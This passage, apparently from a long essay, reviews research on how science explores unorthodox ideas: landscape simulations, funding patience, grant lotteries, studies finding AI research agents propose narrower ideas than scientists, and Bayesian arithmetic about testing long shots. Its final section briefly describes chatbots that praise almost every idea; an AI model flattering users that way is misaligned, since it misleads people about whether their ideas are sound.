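Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) rejected both conclusions in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*. They showed that deliberately seeking novel approaches need not be the best way to search, and that the original work appeared to support dividing labour only because of errors. On more complicated landscapes, where the value of one choice depends on several others, they found reason to doubt that learning from other scientists helps at all.

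Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objected for a different reason. If all-maverick groups always do best, the model gives no reason to have followers, which goes against the common-sense view that some scientists should open up areas and others should work them out in detail. Thoma blamed implausible assumptions, including that scientists can see and move only a short distance from their current approach. A real chemist can read about a promising result on the other side of the field and start working near it the next month. In Thoma's version, scientists can see and move further. Explorers look for approaches far from anyone else's, while extractors look for new approaches close to existing work. Mixed groups then do best, provided that scientists aren't too inflexible or too ignorant of what others are doing.

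Three papers thus used similar landscapes to recommend three different communities. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2018) reproduced Weisberg and Muldoon's results in another programming language, but found that small changes to the scientists' rules could change the results considerably. A funder therefore can't use these models to decide what share of scientists should be mavericks. Their most stable lesson agrees with Zollman's, since *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2016) also found that a mixture of search styles helps only if the problem is hard enough.

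### Choosing experiments at random

All of these models assume that scientists eventually learn the truth about whatever they try. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation*, published in *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026, Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman describe a simulation in which scientists can more easily fool themselves.

According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), simulated scientists who chose experiments at random ended up with the most informative and predictive theories. All the simulated scientists ran experiments on an artificial world, formed theories from the results, and shared both with each other. Those who didn't choose at random picked experiments to confirm their theory, refute it, or settle a disagreement between theories. They rated their own theories highly but were often wrong. Their theories fitted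 their data well, but had led them to collect only a narrow range of it. Dubova calls this an "illusion of progress". Becquerel avoided a similar mistake only because two cloudy days led to an experiment he hadn't planned.

Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), including Dubova, had already tested an earlier version of the claim in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*. They explain that in the earlier version each scientist was a small neural network and the world was a set of bell-shaped clusters of data, which is not much like what most sciences study. They replaced the clusters with four established models of how people sort objects, choose between gambles, name the colour of a printed word, and switch between tasks. A program chose ten experiments at a time for 50 rounds, and they fitted a standard statistical model to the results. They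 compared five ways of choosing experiments, running each one 20 times on each model of human thinking.

Choosing conditions at random usually did at least as well as any other method. On sorting objects, no method beat it, and trying to falsify the current theory did significantly worse. On naming colours, only a method that looked for the most unfamiliar conditions matched it. But on choosing between gambles, falsification did significantly better than random choice. Musslick and colleagues concluded that the best strategy depends on the subject.

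Their scoring also favours random choice. They judged each theory by its average error over every possible experiment, which rewards spreading data evenly over all of them. Scientists often care much more about a few conditions, such as the temperatures at which an engine will run. Random choice also depended on someone having already decided which three to six factors the experiments could vary. The blog post *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) describes a hypothetical researcher on data graphics who puts theory aside and picks charts, tasks and data sets at random. Even she has to start from a list of compatible charts and tasks, which someone drew up with some idea of what matters. In 1924, a physiologist's list of possible experiments would probably not have included placing electrodes on the outside of the head.

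The simulation is therefore better evidence for adding some unplanned experiments than for giving up planned ones, and Dubova says it is too early for scientists to switch to random choice. It also suggests that a field's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is exploring enough, because the agents that explored least had no way of detecting that they were exploring too little.

### What happens when a funder waits

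The closest thing to a field test of exploratory funding comes from American biomedicine. Most academic laboratories in the field depend on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). These grants usually last three to five years, pay for a specified project, and are hard to renew without results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, instead funds people, for five years at a time, and lets them change direction. It treats the first review leniently and gives those it drops about two years to find other money.

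In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists appointed by HHMI in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants. They weighted the comparison group so that its earlier record resembled that of the HHMI scientists. After appointment, the HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent for citations. They also published 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier work.

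HHMI didn't choose its scientists by lottery, and its committee may have spotted talent that a publication record doesn't show. The flops are some evidence against this explanation, because better scientists making the same safe choices should have fewer flops. More hits and more flops together suggest that the scientists were taking bigger risks. But HHMI also provides generous money and prestige, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these from the effect of its patience.

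*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment that isolates the effect of tolerating early failure. Volunteers ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing the location, recipe and price. Those who earned a share of the profits from all 20 rounds tended to make small adjustments to their initial strategy. Those who earned a share only from the last ten rounds lost no pay if they failed early, and they explored more and found the best location more often. Running a lemonade stand is very different from running a laboratory, but the experimenters assigned the pay schemes at random, so talent can't explain the difference.

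### What enters a field when a star dies

Things other than money also keep people out of a subject. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the small subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked before dying while still active with the subfields of similar scientists who lived.

After a star's death, their former collaborators published much less in the subfield. The number of papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by about 8 per cent. These newcomers drew on different earlier literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had been editing journals or sitting on grant committees when they died, so most had not been blocking rivals directly. The economists think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leader while the star was alive. Newcomers were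 also slower to enter subfields where the star's collaborators still had influence over journals and funding.

This is good evidence that a dominant figure can keep useful people away from a subject. It is less clear that science as a whole was exploring too little, because the newcomers were presumably doing worthwhile work before, and the study can't measure what they would have done had they stayed with it.

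Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* describes a similar case in Alzheimer's research, where for decades nearly all the money and attention went to one theory, which blames the disease mainly on amyloid beta, a protein. Scientists who challenged it said their papers were rejected, their grants blocked and their talks cancelled. Amyloid research has been of some use, but the complaint is that hardly anyone could study inflammation, blood vessels or another protein, tau, at the same time. By Kitcher's reasoning, that would be a mistake even if amyloid had always been the most promising theory.

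### Does unusual work pay?

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, measured a paper's novelty by its references. A paper makes a new combination if it cites two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and the combination counts for more if the journals usually have little in common. Of the research articles published in 2001 across all fields, about 11 per cent made at least one new combination.

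The most novel papers were more likely than ordinary ones to reach the top 1 per cent for citations, and their citation counts varied more. But they were less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years, and they appeared in less prestigious journals. Works in Progress reports a similar delay for papers that cross disciplines, which take an average of seven years to reach their citation peak, compared with three for specialised papers. A committee that judges scientists on their last three years of work will tend to miss the successes of those who tried something unusual.

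In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015) analysed 6.4 million biomedical and chemical abstracts published between 1934 and 2008. They treated chemicals as points in a network and recorded whether each paper introduced a new chemical, linked two known ones for the first time, or returned to a known link. Most papers returned to known links. Innovative papers attracted more citations on average, but they estimated that the extra citations did not make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish. They suggest that scientists who take such risks are gambling on winning a major prize.

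That estimate involves some guesswork, because failed projects don't leave abstracts behind. In a companion paper, *Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Collective Discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues compared how quickly different strategies would uncover the network of chemical relationships, leaving careers aside. The cautious strategy that scientists actually followed worked well when little of the network was known but was inefficient in a mature field. In the model, taking more risk became more efficient as the field matured, but scientists had grown more cautious over time. Publishing failed experiments would also have sped up discovery. Of all the field studies, this one comes closest to showing that a community explores too little, though it assumes that every new link between two chemicals is equally valuable.

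Reviewers add to the caution. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) recruited 142 medical researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals to score. The researchers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the problems. The study can't show that these low scores were wrong, since nobody carried out all the proposals to see which would succeed.

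### Grants by lottery

If reviewers mark down unusual proposals, funders can limit the reviewers' role and choose winners partly by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which are worth NZ$150,000 each. Reviewers check only whether a proposal is workable and could transform its field, and the council then draws the winners at random from those that pass. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the British Academy have also tried partial lotteries.

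Suppose 30 proposals pass the check, five of them are unusual, and there is money for ten. A panel that ranks all 30 and dislikes unusual work might fund none of the five. A lottery gives each proposal a one-in-three chance, so on average it would fund between one and two of the unusual ones. It doesn't help proposals that fail the check, or scientists who never apply because they expect to fail it.

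Shahar Avin's *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019) adds a funding agency to Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape model. Funding schemes with some random allocation did significantly better than peer review on large landscapes, but their advantage was less clear on smaller ones. *Randomness in Science*, a forum post, describes a similar result from a 2009 model by Zollman, in which a journal did best by publishing relatively few papers, chosen at random from those above a quality threshold.

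Real lotteries have produced much less evidence. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants to the New Zealand scheme for *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding*, and found that 63 per cent approved of a lottery for Explorer Grants, but only 40 per cent approved of one for other grants. This shows that scientists will accept a lottery for risky work, but not that the lottery led to better discoveries. Testing that would take many more grants and about a decade.

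Reviewers also have information about proposals that a lottery would ignore. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, examined more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, even after controlling for the applicant's record. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data and found that scores predicted very little among the best-scoring fifth of proposals. Both findings fit a scheme in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and a lottery chooses among the good ones, but they do not support a lottery open to everybody.

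### Novel ideas and false ones

Field evidence, most of it from biomedicine, makes it likely that biomedicine explores somewhat less than it should. But nearly all of this evidence concerns work that was new or unfashionable, and most such work isn't false. Wang and colleagues measure a paper's novelty by the combination of journals it cites. A paper that cites a materials journal alongside an immunology journal can therefore count as highly novel even if all its claims are conventional, while a paper on telepathy that cites only the usual journals of psychical research would not count as novel at all. The newcomers who entered a field after a star's death were publishing in ordinary journals, so reviewers had already rejected most of the ideas they considered wrong.

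The high citation rates are evidence about the benefits of being right, which a false hypothesis can't provide, so they don't show that wrong research programs are valuable. The studies also don't measure by-products separately. Some of the HHMI scientists' flops may have produced a useful instrument or data set, but the economists counted only citations.

The evidence on patience probably does carry over, because useful by-products can take as long to appear as correct theories, or longer. Ten years passed between Berger's first recording and Adrian's confirmation, so a three-year grant awarded in 1924 would have produced only doubtful traces.

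Reviewers' dislike of novelty is harder to interpret, because some of the ideas they mark down are false. When a funder overrides a low score for a false idea, the project can be valuable only through its by-products. The partial lotteries don't test whether those by-products justify the funding, because they draw only from proposals that reviewers have passed. To test this, a funder would have to support a random sample of the projects its reviewers had rejected as wrong, and record what they produced over many years.

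## Do AI research systems explore less than human scientists?

Nobody can make thousands of biologists read the same five papers and each propose a project, but this experiment is easy to run with AI research agents. Several groups ran versions of it in 2026, and most found that the agents' ideas were more similar to one another than human ideas were. Some of the differences were small, though, and one large study found no difference for models that reason before they answer. In the same year, AI systems settled famous mathematical problems in ways that surprised experts.

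### Many ideas, close together

For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), Tang and Yang collected 219,655 ideas from AI agents in 155 research areas, ranging from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. Each run started from the titles and abstracts of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025. Tang and Yang combined five language models with five agent frameworks, which are the instructions and tools built around a model. In the simplest framework, the model was asked once for a novel idea. In the other four, it criticised its own drafts, passed them through a series of checks, played both sides of a dialogue between a postdoc and a PhD student, or entered rival hypotheses in a tournament. These four also let the model search older literature.

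Tang and Yang then turned every idea and every human paper into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The distance between two embeddings is 0 for identical texts and close to 1 for unrelated ones.

| | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth (average distance between two ideas in one area) | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
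| Share of next year's most frequent topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

For breadth, the human papers were the starting papers themselves. For the other measures, they were later papers that cited at least one of the five.

The AI ideas were narrower in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics. The average distance was still below the human figure when the ideas came from different models (0.570) or different frameworks (0.572).

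We can get a feel for the size of the gap by converting it into an effective number of ideas. A common formula for this is the Vendi score. If every pair in a set of ten ideas has the same similarity *s*, which is 1 minus the distance, the score is

exp(−λ₁ ln λ₁ − 9λ₂ ln λ₂), where λ₁ = (1 + 9s)/10 and λ₂ = (1 − s)/10.

Ten identical ideas score 1 and ten unrelated ideas score 10. At the average similarities Tang and Yang measured, the difference between human papers and AI ideas is real but modest. Ten human papers score about 6.5 and ten AI ideas about 6.0, which is what nine human papers would score.

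The gap in distance from the starting papers is larger, but the experiment's design probably accounts for some of it. An idea that combines five papers will tend to lie near their midpoint, whereas a human paper counted as a follow-up if it cited just one of the five, perhaps in passing.

The other two measures are weaker evidence about exploration. One rewards covering next year's most frequent topics, which many other people are about to work on, so an agent with an unorthodox hypothesis would score badly. The other, the citation score, compares the human papers' own citations with those of the 20 human papers nearest to each AI idea. Among human papers, the citations of a paper's neighbours correlated only weakly (0.155) with its own.

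Four of the five models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, and one of them, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had the narrowest ideas, with a breadth of 0.518 against 0.585 for its comparison papers. However, its ideas were in areas about as well cited as human follow-up work. One strong model can't establish a trend, but this result gives no reason to expect that capability alone will make ideas more varied.

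Tang and Yang also assessed the research question and the method of each idea separately. The agents mostly found new ways to work on problems they had been given. Only 10.5 per cent of the ideas addressed a question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4 per cent used a new method.

### Asking ten models instead of one

If one model keeps returning to the same few ideas, an obvious response is to ask several models. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar et al., 2026) tested this with 12 leading models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. The researchers gave each model the full text of 50 materials science papers and 52 biology papers, and asked for new hypotheses extending each paper.

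In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model had an effective number of 2.9, compared with 3.6 for ten hypotheses from ten different models. In biology, the figure rose from 2.6 to 3.1. As a check, the models also had to infer each paper's original hypothesis from a summary of its experiments, a task with a right answer. Their outputs were more alike on that task, as they should have been, but the open-ended task produced less variety than Bisht and colleagues had expected.

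Suppose each distinct hypothesis has an independent 2 per cent chance of being right, as in the earlier example of fifty attempts at four ideas. The chance that at least one of ten hypotheses is right would then be 5.7 per cent if they came from one model, 7 per cent if they came from different models, and 18 per cent if they were fully independent.

The experiment had no human comparison group. Ten materials scientists asked to extend the same paper might also have produced three or four ideas between them, especially if they had all trained in the same subfield. The result is good evidence that switching models adds little variety, but it does not show that people would have produced more varied ideas.

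### Hypotheses that predict no effect

The study with the most scientists gave a more favourable result on diversity. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the puzzle addressed by each of 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. They gave the puzzles and their context, without the preprints' answers, to 26 models and asked for hypotheses. Then they invited the preprints' authors to rate a selection of the hypotheses. Removing careless responses left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

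Nineteen of the models were chat models that answer straight away, and their hypotheses clustered together. The other seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity between the reasoning models' hypotheses and the authors' own, and they got the same result with other embeddings.

Bao and colleagues' experiment set a different task from Tang and Yang's, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Bao and colleagues supplied a puzzle that a human scientist had already chosen, so they measured how varied the answers were. Tang and Yang let the agents choose the question, and the agents rarely chose a new one. Models may therefore match people at answering a given question in different ways but be worse at finding different questions to ask.

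Even the reasoning models rarely predicted that something would have no effect or that two groups would not differ. Human authors made such predictions in 0.8 per cent of the papers, and every model made them much less often. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where human authors made one, none of the models did. Adding the paper's introduction to the prompt did not close the gap, and agents that could search the web rarely made such predictions either.

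These predictions are uncommon, so their absence hardly affects a measure of overall diversity. But some unorthodox hypotheses are predictions of this kind, because they deny an effect that everyone else expects. In February 1896, for example, Becquerel would have been right to predict that sunlight made no difference to his uranium salts.

The scientists were cautious too. The probability that a hypothesis was true affected their willingness to pursue it about two and a half times as strongly as its novelty did. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue any of the AI hypotheses, although they did not rate the hypotheses as worse. All the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may explain some of this reluctance. If researchers keep picking the safe suggestions from a varied AI list, their field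 can still become narrower.

### When agents do the research

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which evaluators rated a language model's ideas as more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the novelty advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. The models were from 2024 and 2025. The higher novelty scores are compatible with the clustering that Tang and Yang found, because an idea can seem novel by itself even if a hundred runs produce much the same one.

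In November 2026, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues ran a much larger test of finished work, *A Society of AI Scientists*. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) describes how 35 human-run laboratories let 936 agents work for twelve weeks. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and reviewed one another's work.

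Two Gemini models then compared 202 of these studies with similar human preprints, without being told which were which. The agents' studies scored about two points higher out of ten for rigour, but 0.39 points lower for novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) put the novelty result in its headline, although the gap is small.

The true gap may be larger, because AI judges are unreliable on novelty. Bao and colleagues found that no AI judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than human ones. One gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 and the human ones 4.36. If the Gemini judges in Ahmad and Schmidgall's study shared this bias, they rated the agents too favorably.

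The same study also compared agents with human scientists in a way that did not depend on an overall novelty score. Many agents had chosen to work on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on this subject with 166 human papers from major conferences. They found that 90 per cent of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem setting, against 20 per cent of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a fault in a test system that the agents had built. Maier reports that only 11 per cent of the agents' studies offered a fix that beat the best existing method, against 76 per cent of the human papers.

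This is the closest any of the experiments comes to counting by-products, such as new methods and benchmarks. Only 22.6 per cent of the agents' studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so there were many failed studies that could have produced by-products.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the agents. Conferences select papers partly for new methods, but nobody had selected the agents' studies that way. The agents' community also gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, so a careful diagnosis earned credit even without a solution. A random sample of rejected human papers would have been a better match.

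### What happens to whole fields

AI can also narrow research through the choices of the people who use it. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in the natural sciences. The final version, which *Nature* accepted, covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025, and used a language model to identify those that used AI methods. In repeated samples, the AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less ground in an embedding space than the papers without AI.

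The 4.63 per cent figure compares papers that used AI with papers that did not, and only 0.75 per cent of the papers used AI. The paper's abstract presents this as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but it does not mean that science as a whole covers 4.63 per cent less ground than it would have without AI. Most of the AI methods were also much older than today's research agents. Support vector machines, which sort data into classes and became popular in the 1990s, were among the most common.

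The narrowing probably happens because AI methods need data, so scientists who use them go where data are plentiful. They have a personal incentive to do so, since researchers who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Some of that difference may be because ambitious scientists adopt new tools sooner, but it persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers.

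AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had the opposite effect. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins with known structures. Biologists had neglected these proteins because they lacked data on them, which AlphaFold provided. Early drug development has not yet shifted towards them. An AI tool may therefore narrow a field if it relies on existing data, but widen it if it supplies data where there were none.

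The human standard of comparison also changes over time. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) describes research by Beichen Lu and colleagues on computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured how unevenly attention was spread over research keywords, on a scale where 0 means perfectly even. The figure rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025, and more than half of researchers' moves between subfields were into AI. An AI agent that matched the variety of computer science research in 2025 would be matching a field that was more concentrated than in 2017.

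### Unexpected proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about problems such as dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Finding the best division is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody expects a fast method to exist, so people use approximations. The conjecture implies that for many such problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation is also NP-hard.

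Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for years. Proofs in this area often rely on a code, a redundant way of writing down a solution so that a checker can test it by reading only a few symbols. The AI proof recursively constructs what Moshkovitz calls a "completely new bizarre code" instead of using either of the familiar ones, the long code and the short code. She still thinks a proof may exist that uses a different code she considers more natural. Human researchers often let their sense of what is natural guide a search, and here it may have led them away from a proof that works.

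Other results contradicted what experts expected. In 2007, Aaronson and a colleague asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation efficiently if it had access to the right classical database. Most experts thought the answer was no, but OpenAI's system proved that it is yes. In November the system settled how fast a computer can multiply two large *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers. The time needed grows roughly as *n* to the power 9/4, though Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that colleagues often felt extremely confident that the power was 2.

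An earlier case suggests how such beliefs hold people back. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the work as innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools themselves were not new. In that article, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people made limited progress because they believed the conjecture was true. By Kitcher's reasoning, some of them should have looked for a counterexample anyway.

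These are strong cases of AI departing from expert opinion, but the unorthodox answers were correct, as Wegener's was, so these cases are not evidence about the value of false hypotheses.

People also posed the problems, many of which were famous. *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone result on unique games when they heard rumours of the AI proof. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying in August 2026 that the company's Astra model wasn't posing interesting new conjectures or building new branches of mathematics. This fits the pattern of new methods and old questions in Tang and Yang's data.

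As with the historical anecdotes, we see the successes without a count of the failures. Brown said OpenAI had by then tried other major problems without success, but did not say how many. Failures are also easier to absorb in mathematics. A program such as Lean can check a formal proof automatically, so testing takes little effort and *t* in the earlier inequality is close to zero. An AI system can therefore try a thousand strange constructions and discard 999 of them, which would be impractical for a chemist who had to make and test a thousand strange compounds.

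### Why the ideas converge

Bisht and colleagues attribute the convergence partly to the models' training data. Journals publish successes and leave out most failures, so a model trained on them learns which ideas worked but little about what people tried and abandoned. In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a much simpler system on a laboratory's unpublished failed reactions, and it chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. This shows that records of failure can improve predictions, but not that they would make a language model's ideas more varied.

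Bisht and colleagues also blame preference training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Raters tend to like familiar answers, and Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that this training reduces the variety of a model's output.

The shortage of negative results in the training data looks like a better explanation than preference training for why models rarely predict "no effect". Bao and colleagues found that base models, which have not had preference training, did not consistently make this prediction more or less often than models that have. Preference training may still reduce other kinds of variety, but not inevitably, because developers also train reasoning models after they have learned from text, and those models matched the authors' diversity.

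The prompts probably explain a good part of Tang and Yang's results. The simplest framework had only the five starting papers to work from, and its ideas stayed closest to them, at a distance of 0.265, compared with 0.313 to 0.382 for the frameworks that could search the literature. One prompt also called for creative thinking but limited the agent to simple experiments within the budget of an academic laboratory, which would have ruled out Google's cold fusion project.

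Demanding novelty is evidently not enough to produce variety. The Agent Laboratory framework had the most extravagant instructions, which were to produce an idea that was "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas moved further from the starting papers than any other framework's, at 0.382, close to the human 0.410. But they were also the most alike, with a breadth of only 0.541. Whatever the field, the same prompt told the framework to specify which machine learning models the project would use and which data sets it would train them on. Two ideas about parasites would therefore both tend to become machine learning projects, far from the original papers but close to each other.

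Agents can also converge because they watch each other. In controlled trials within the 936-agent study, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader. Zollman's simulated doctors did something similar when they all saw the same unlucky results. This kind of convergence depends on who sees which results, so better training data or a different prompt would not necessarily prevent it.

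### What the distances measure

Most of these findings rely on distances between embeddings, and it is doubtful that such distances measure heterodoxy. Bao and colleagues tested whether distance could predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel, and found that it did little better than chance.

One reason is that an embedding mostly reflects what a text is about. "Bacteria cause most stomach ulcers" and "bacteria do not cause most stomach ulcers" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings will usually be close, even though the first claim contradicted standard medicine in 1982. An abstract of the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would probably be placed close to decades of human papers on the same conjecture, and the strange code that astonished Moshkovitz would hardly change that. Meanwhile, a routine project can look distant just because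 it applies a familiar method to an unusual subject.

Writing style may also distort the comparison. In Tang and Yang's experiment, each framework's ideas followed a fixed format, while the human papers came from thousands of authors. Some of the 0.045 difference in breadth could reflect differences in style rather than in ideas.

Expert ratings come closer to measuring heterodoxy. Bao and colleagues asked scientists how likely each hypothesis was to be true, but the scientists rated only AI hypotheses, so nobody knows whether human ones would have seemed more or less probable. Bao and colleagues also trained a model to predict the ratings, and in biology it picked the more novel of two hypotheses 69 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that such a model learns the current taste of a field. A model trained on geologists' ratings in 1930 would have learned to give low ratings to continental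 drift.

No measure of a proposal's text can detect by-products either, since by-products appear only once someone does the work. Berger's earlier experiment became the first human EEG when he swapped the plugs, so descriptions of the two experiments would have used almost all the same words.

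## How can a useful long shot be told from a crank theory?

A funder has to judge an idea by how people work on it, because the wording of a proposal is a poor guide to its value. A long shot and a crank theory can even share a hypothesis. Google's team and the lifelong believers in cold fusion studied the same claim, but Google's team had agreed beforehand to publish whatever it found.

A funder can ask four questions before anyone knows whether a hypothesis is true. Here are the answers for three false ones:

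| | Becquerel, March 1896 | Berger, 1920 | Blondlot, 1904 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cheap test? | Yes, five hours in a dark drawer | No, he needed better instruments | Yes, remove the prism |
| Do failed tests change the program? | Yes, gradually | He changed instruments but kept the hypothesis | No |
| Can non-believers use the results? | Yes, anyone could repeat the plates | Hardly, and a reviewer doubted his temperature readings | No |
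| Has it predicted anything new that came true? | Yes | No | Only according to observers who expected it |

The marks distinguish Becquerel from Blondlot. They also show that a cheap test is of little use if the researchers ignore the result.

But these questions fail for Berger. In 1920 his record looked more like Blondlot's than Becquerel's, and a funder who relied on the questions would have stopped paying him four years before the first human EEG. By-products count only under the third question, and they often come late. The questions are therefore better for identifying a program that is already useful than one that will become useful.

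### Progress and decline in 1896

Becquerel's work in 1896 is a convenient test of Lakatos's standard because the whole episode took nine months. The hard core of Becquerel's program was the claim that phosphorescence produces penetrating rays. His first plates in February confirmed a new prediction, so the program was progressive at that point.

In March, when uranium marked photographic plates in the dark, Becquerel kept the core of his theory and added to its protective belt the assumption that uranium had an invisible, long-lived phosphorescence. After that, the theory predicted none of his important findings. By November, the uranium's radiation still had not faded, and the program was degenerating.

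Lakatos's standard gives the right result here, but only when applied in November. In February, the false theory had one success and no failures. In March, it seemed to have a second success, Troost's result with zinc sulfide, which no one had yet failed to reproduce.

A good program can look degenerate while it is young, because its members are still guessing at the auxiliary assumptions around its core idea and have not had time to work out new predictions. Continental drift looked poor for decades because it had no convincing mechanism and hardly anyone was working on it. If a program looks degenerate, that is therefore a reason to keep its next grant small, but a weak reason to forbid the work.

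### Most long shots that pass a test are false

Suppose scientists test 1,000 long shots, of which 1 per cent are true. The test passes 80 per cent of the true ideas (its power) and 5 per cent of the false ones (its false-positive rate).

| | True ideas | False ideas | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After passing one test | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| After passing an independent repeat | 6.4 | about 2.5 | 72% |

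We can get the same figures from odds. Passing the test multiplies the odds that an idea is true by 0.80/0.05, or 16. A long shot's odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 16 to 99 after one pass, and reach 256 to 99 after two. A conventional hypothesis with an even chance of being true starts at 1 to 1, so a single pass makes it 94 per cent likely. The same result can therefore be a good reason to believe an ordinary idea but not a strange one.

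The repeat adds little work, because only about 58 ideas need it, but it has to be independent. Suppose a fifth of the false ideas that passed, or ten ideas, passed because of a flaw in the method, and the second laboratory uses the same method. Those ten pass again, and the share of true ideas among those that pass both tests falls from 72 to 35 per cent. Dozens of scientists confirmed N-rays by repeating a flawed method.

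Failed tests also vary in how strongly they count against an idea. Failing a test with 80 per cent power cuts the idea's odds to about a fifth of what they were, while failing one with 10 per cent power cuts them by only about 5 per cent. A believer who complains that the test was too weak may be right, but it matters a good deal whether they said so before seeing the result.

Testing capacity limits how many ideas researchers can explore. If each test were a clinical trial with 300 patients, testing all 1,000 ideas and repeating the successful trials would take about 317,000 patients, or nearly 50,000 for each real treatment confirmed. A cheap preliminary test can be very useful even if it is crude. Suppose a laboratory screen first passes 80 per cent of the true ideas and 20 per cent of the false ones. If its errors are independent of the trials' errors, the number of patients per confirmed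 treatment falls to about 13,000.

### Checkers that agree with everyone

Many people now ask a chatbot to check their ideas, which is easy but may not test the ideas at all. If a chatbot praises 95 per cent of good ideas and 90 per cent of bad ones, its praise multiplies the odds that an idea is good by only 1.06. An idea with a 1 per cent chance of being good still has roughly a 1 per cent chance after the chatbot praises it.

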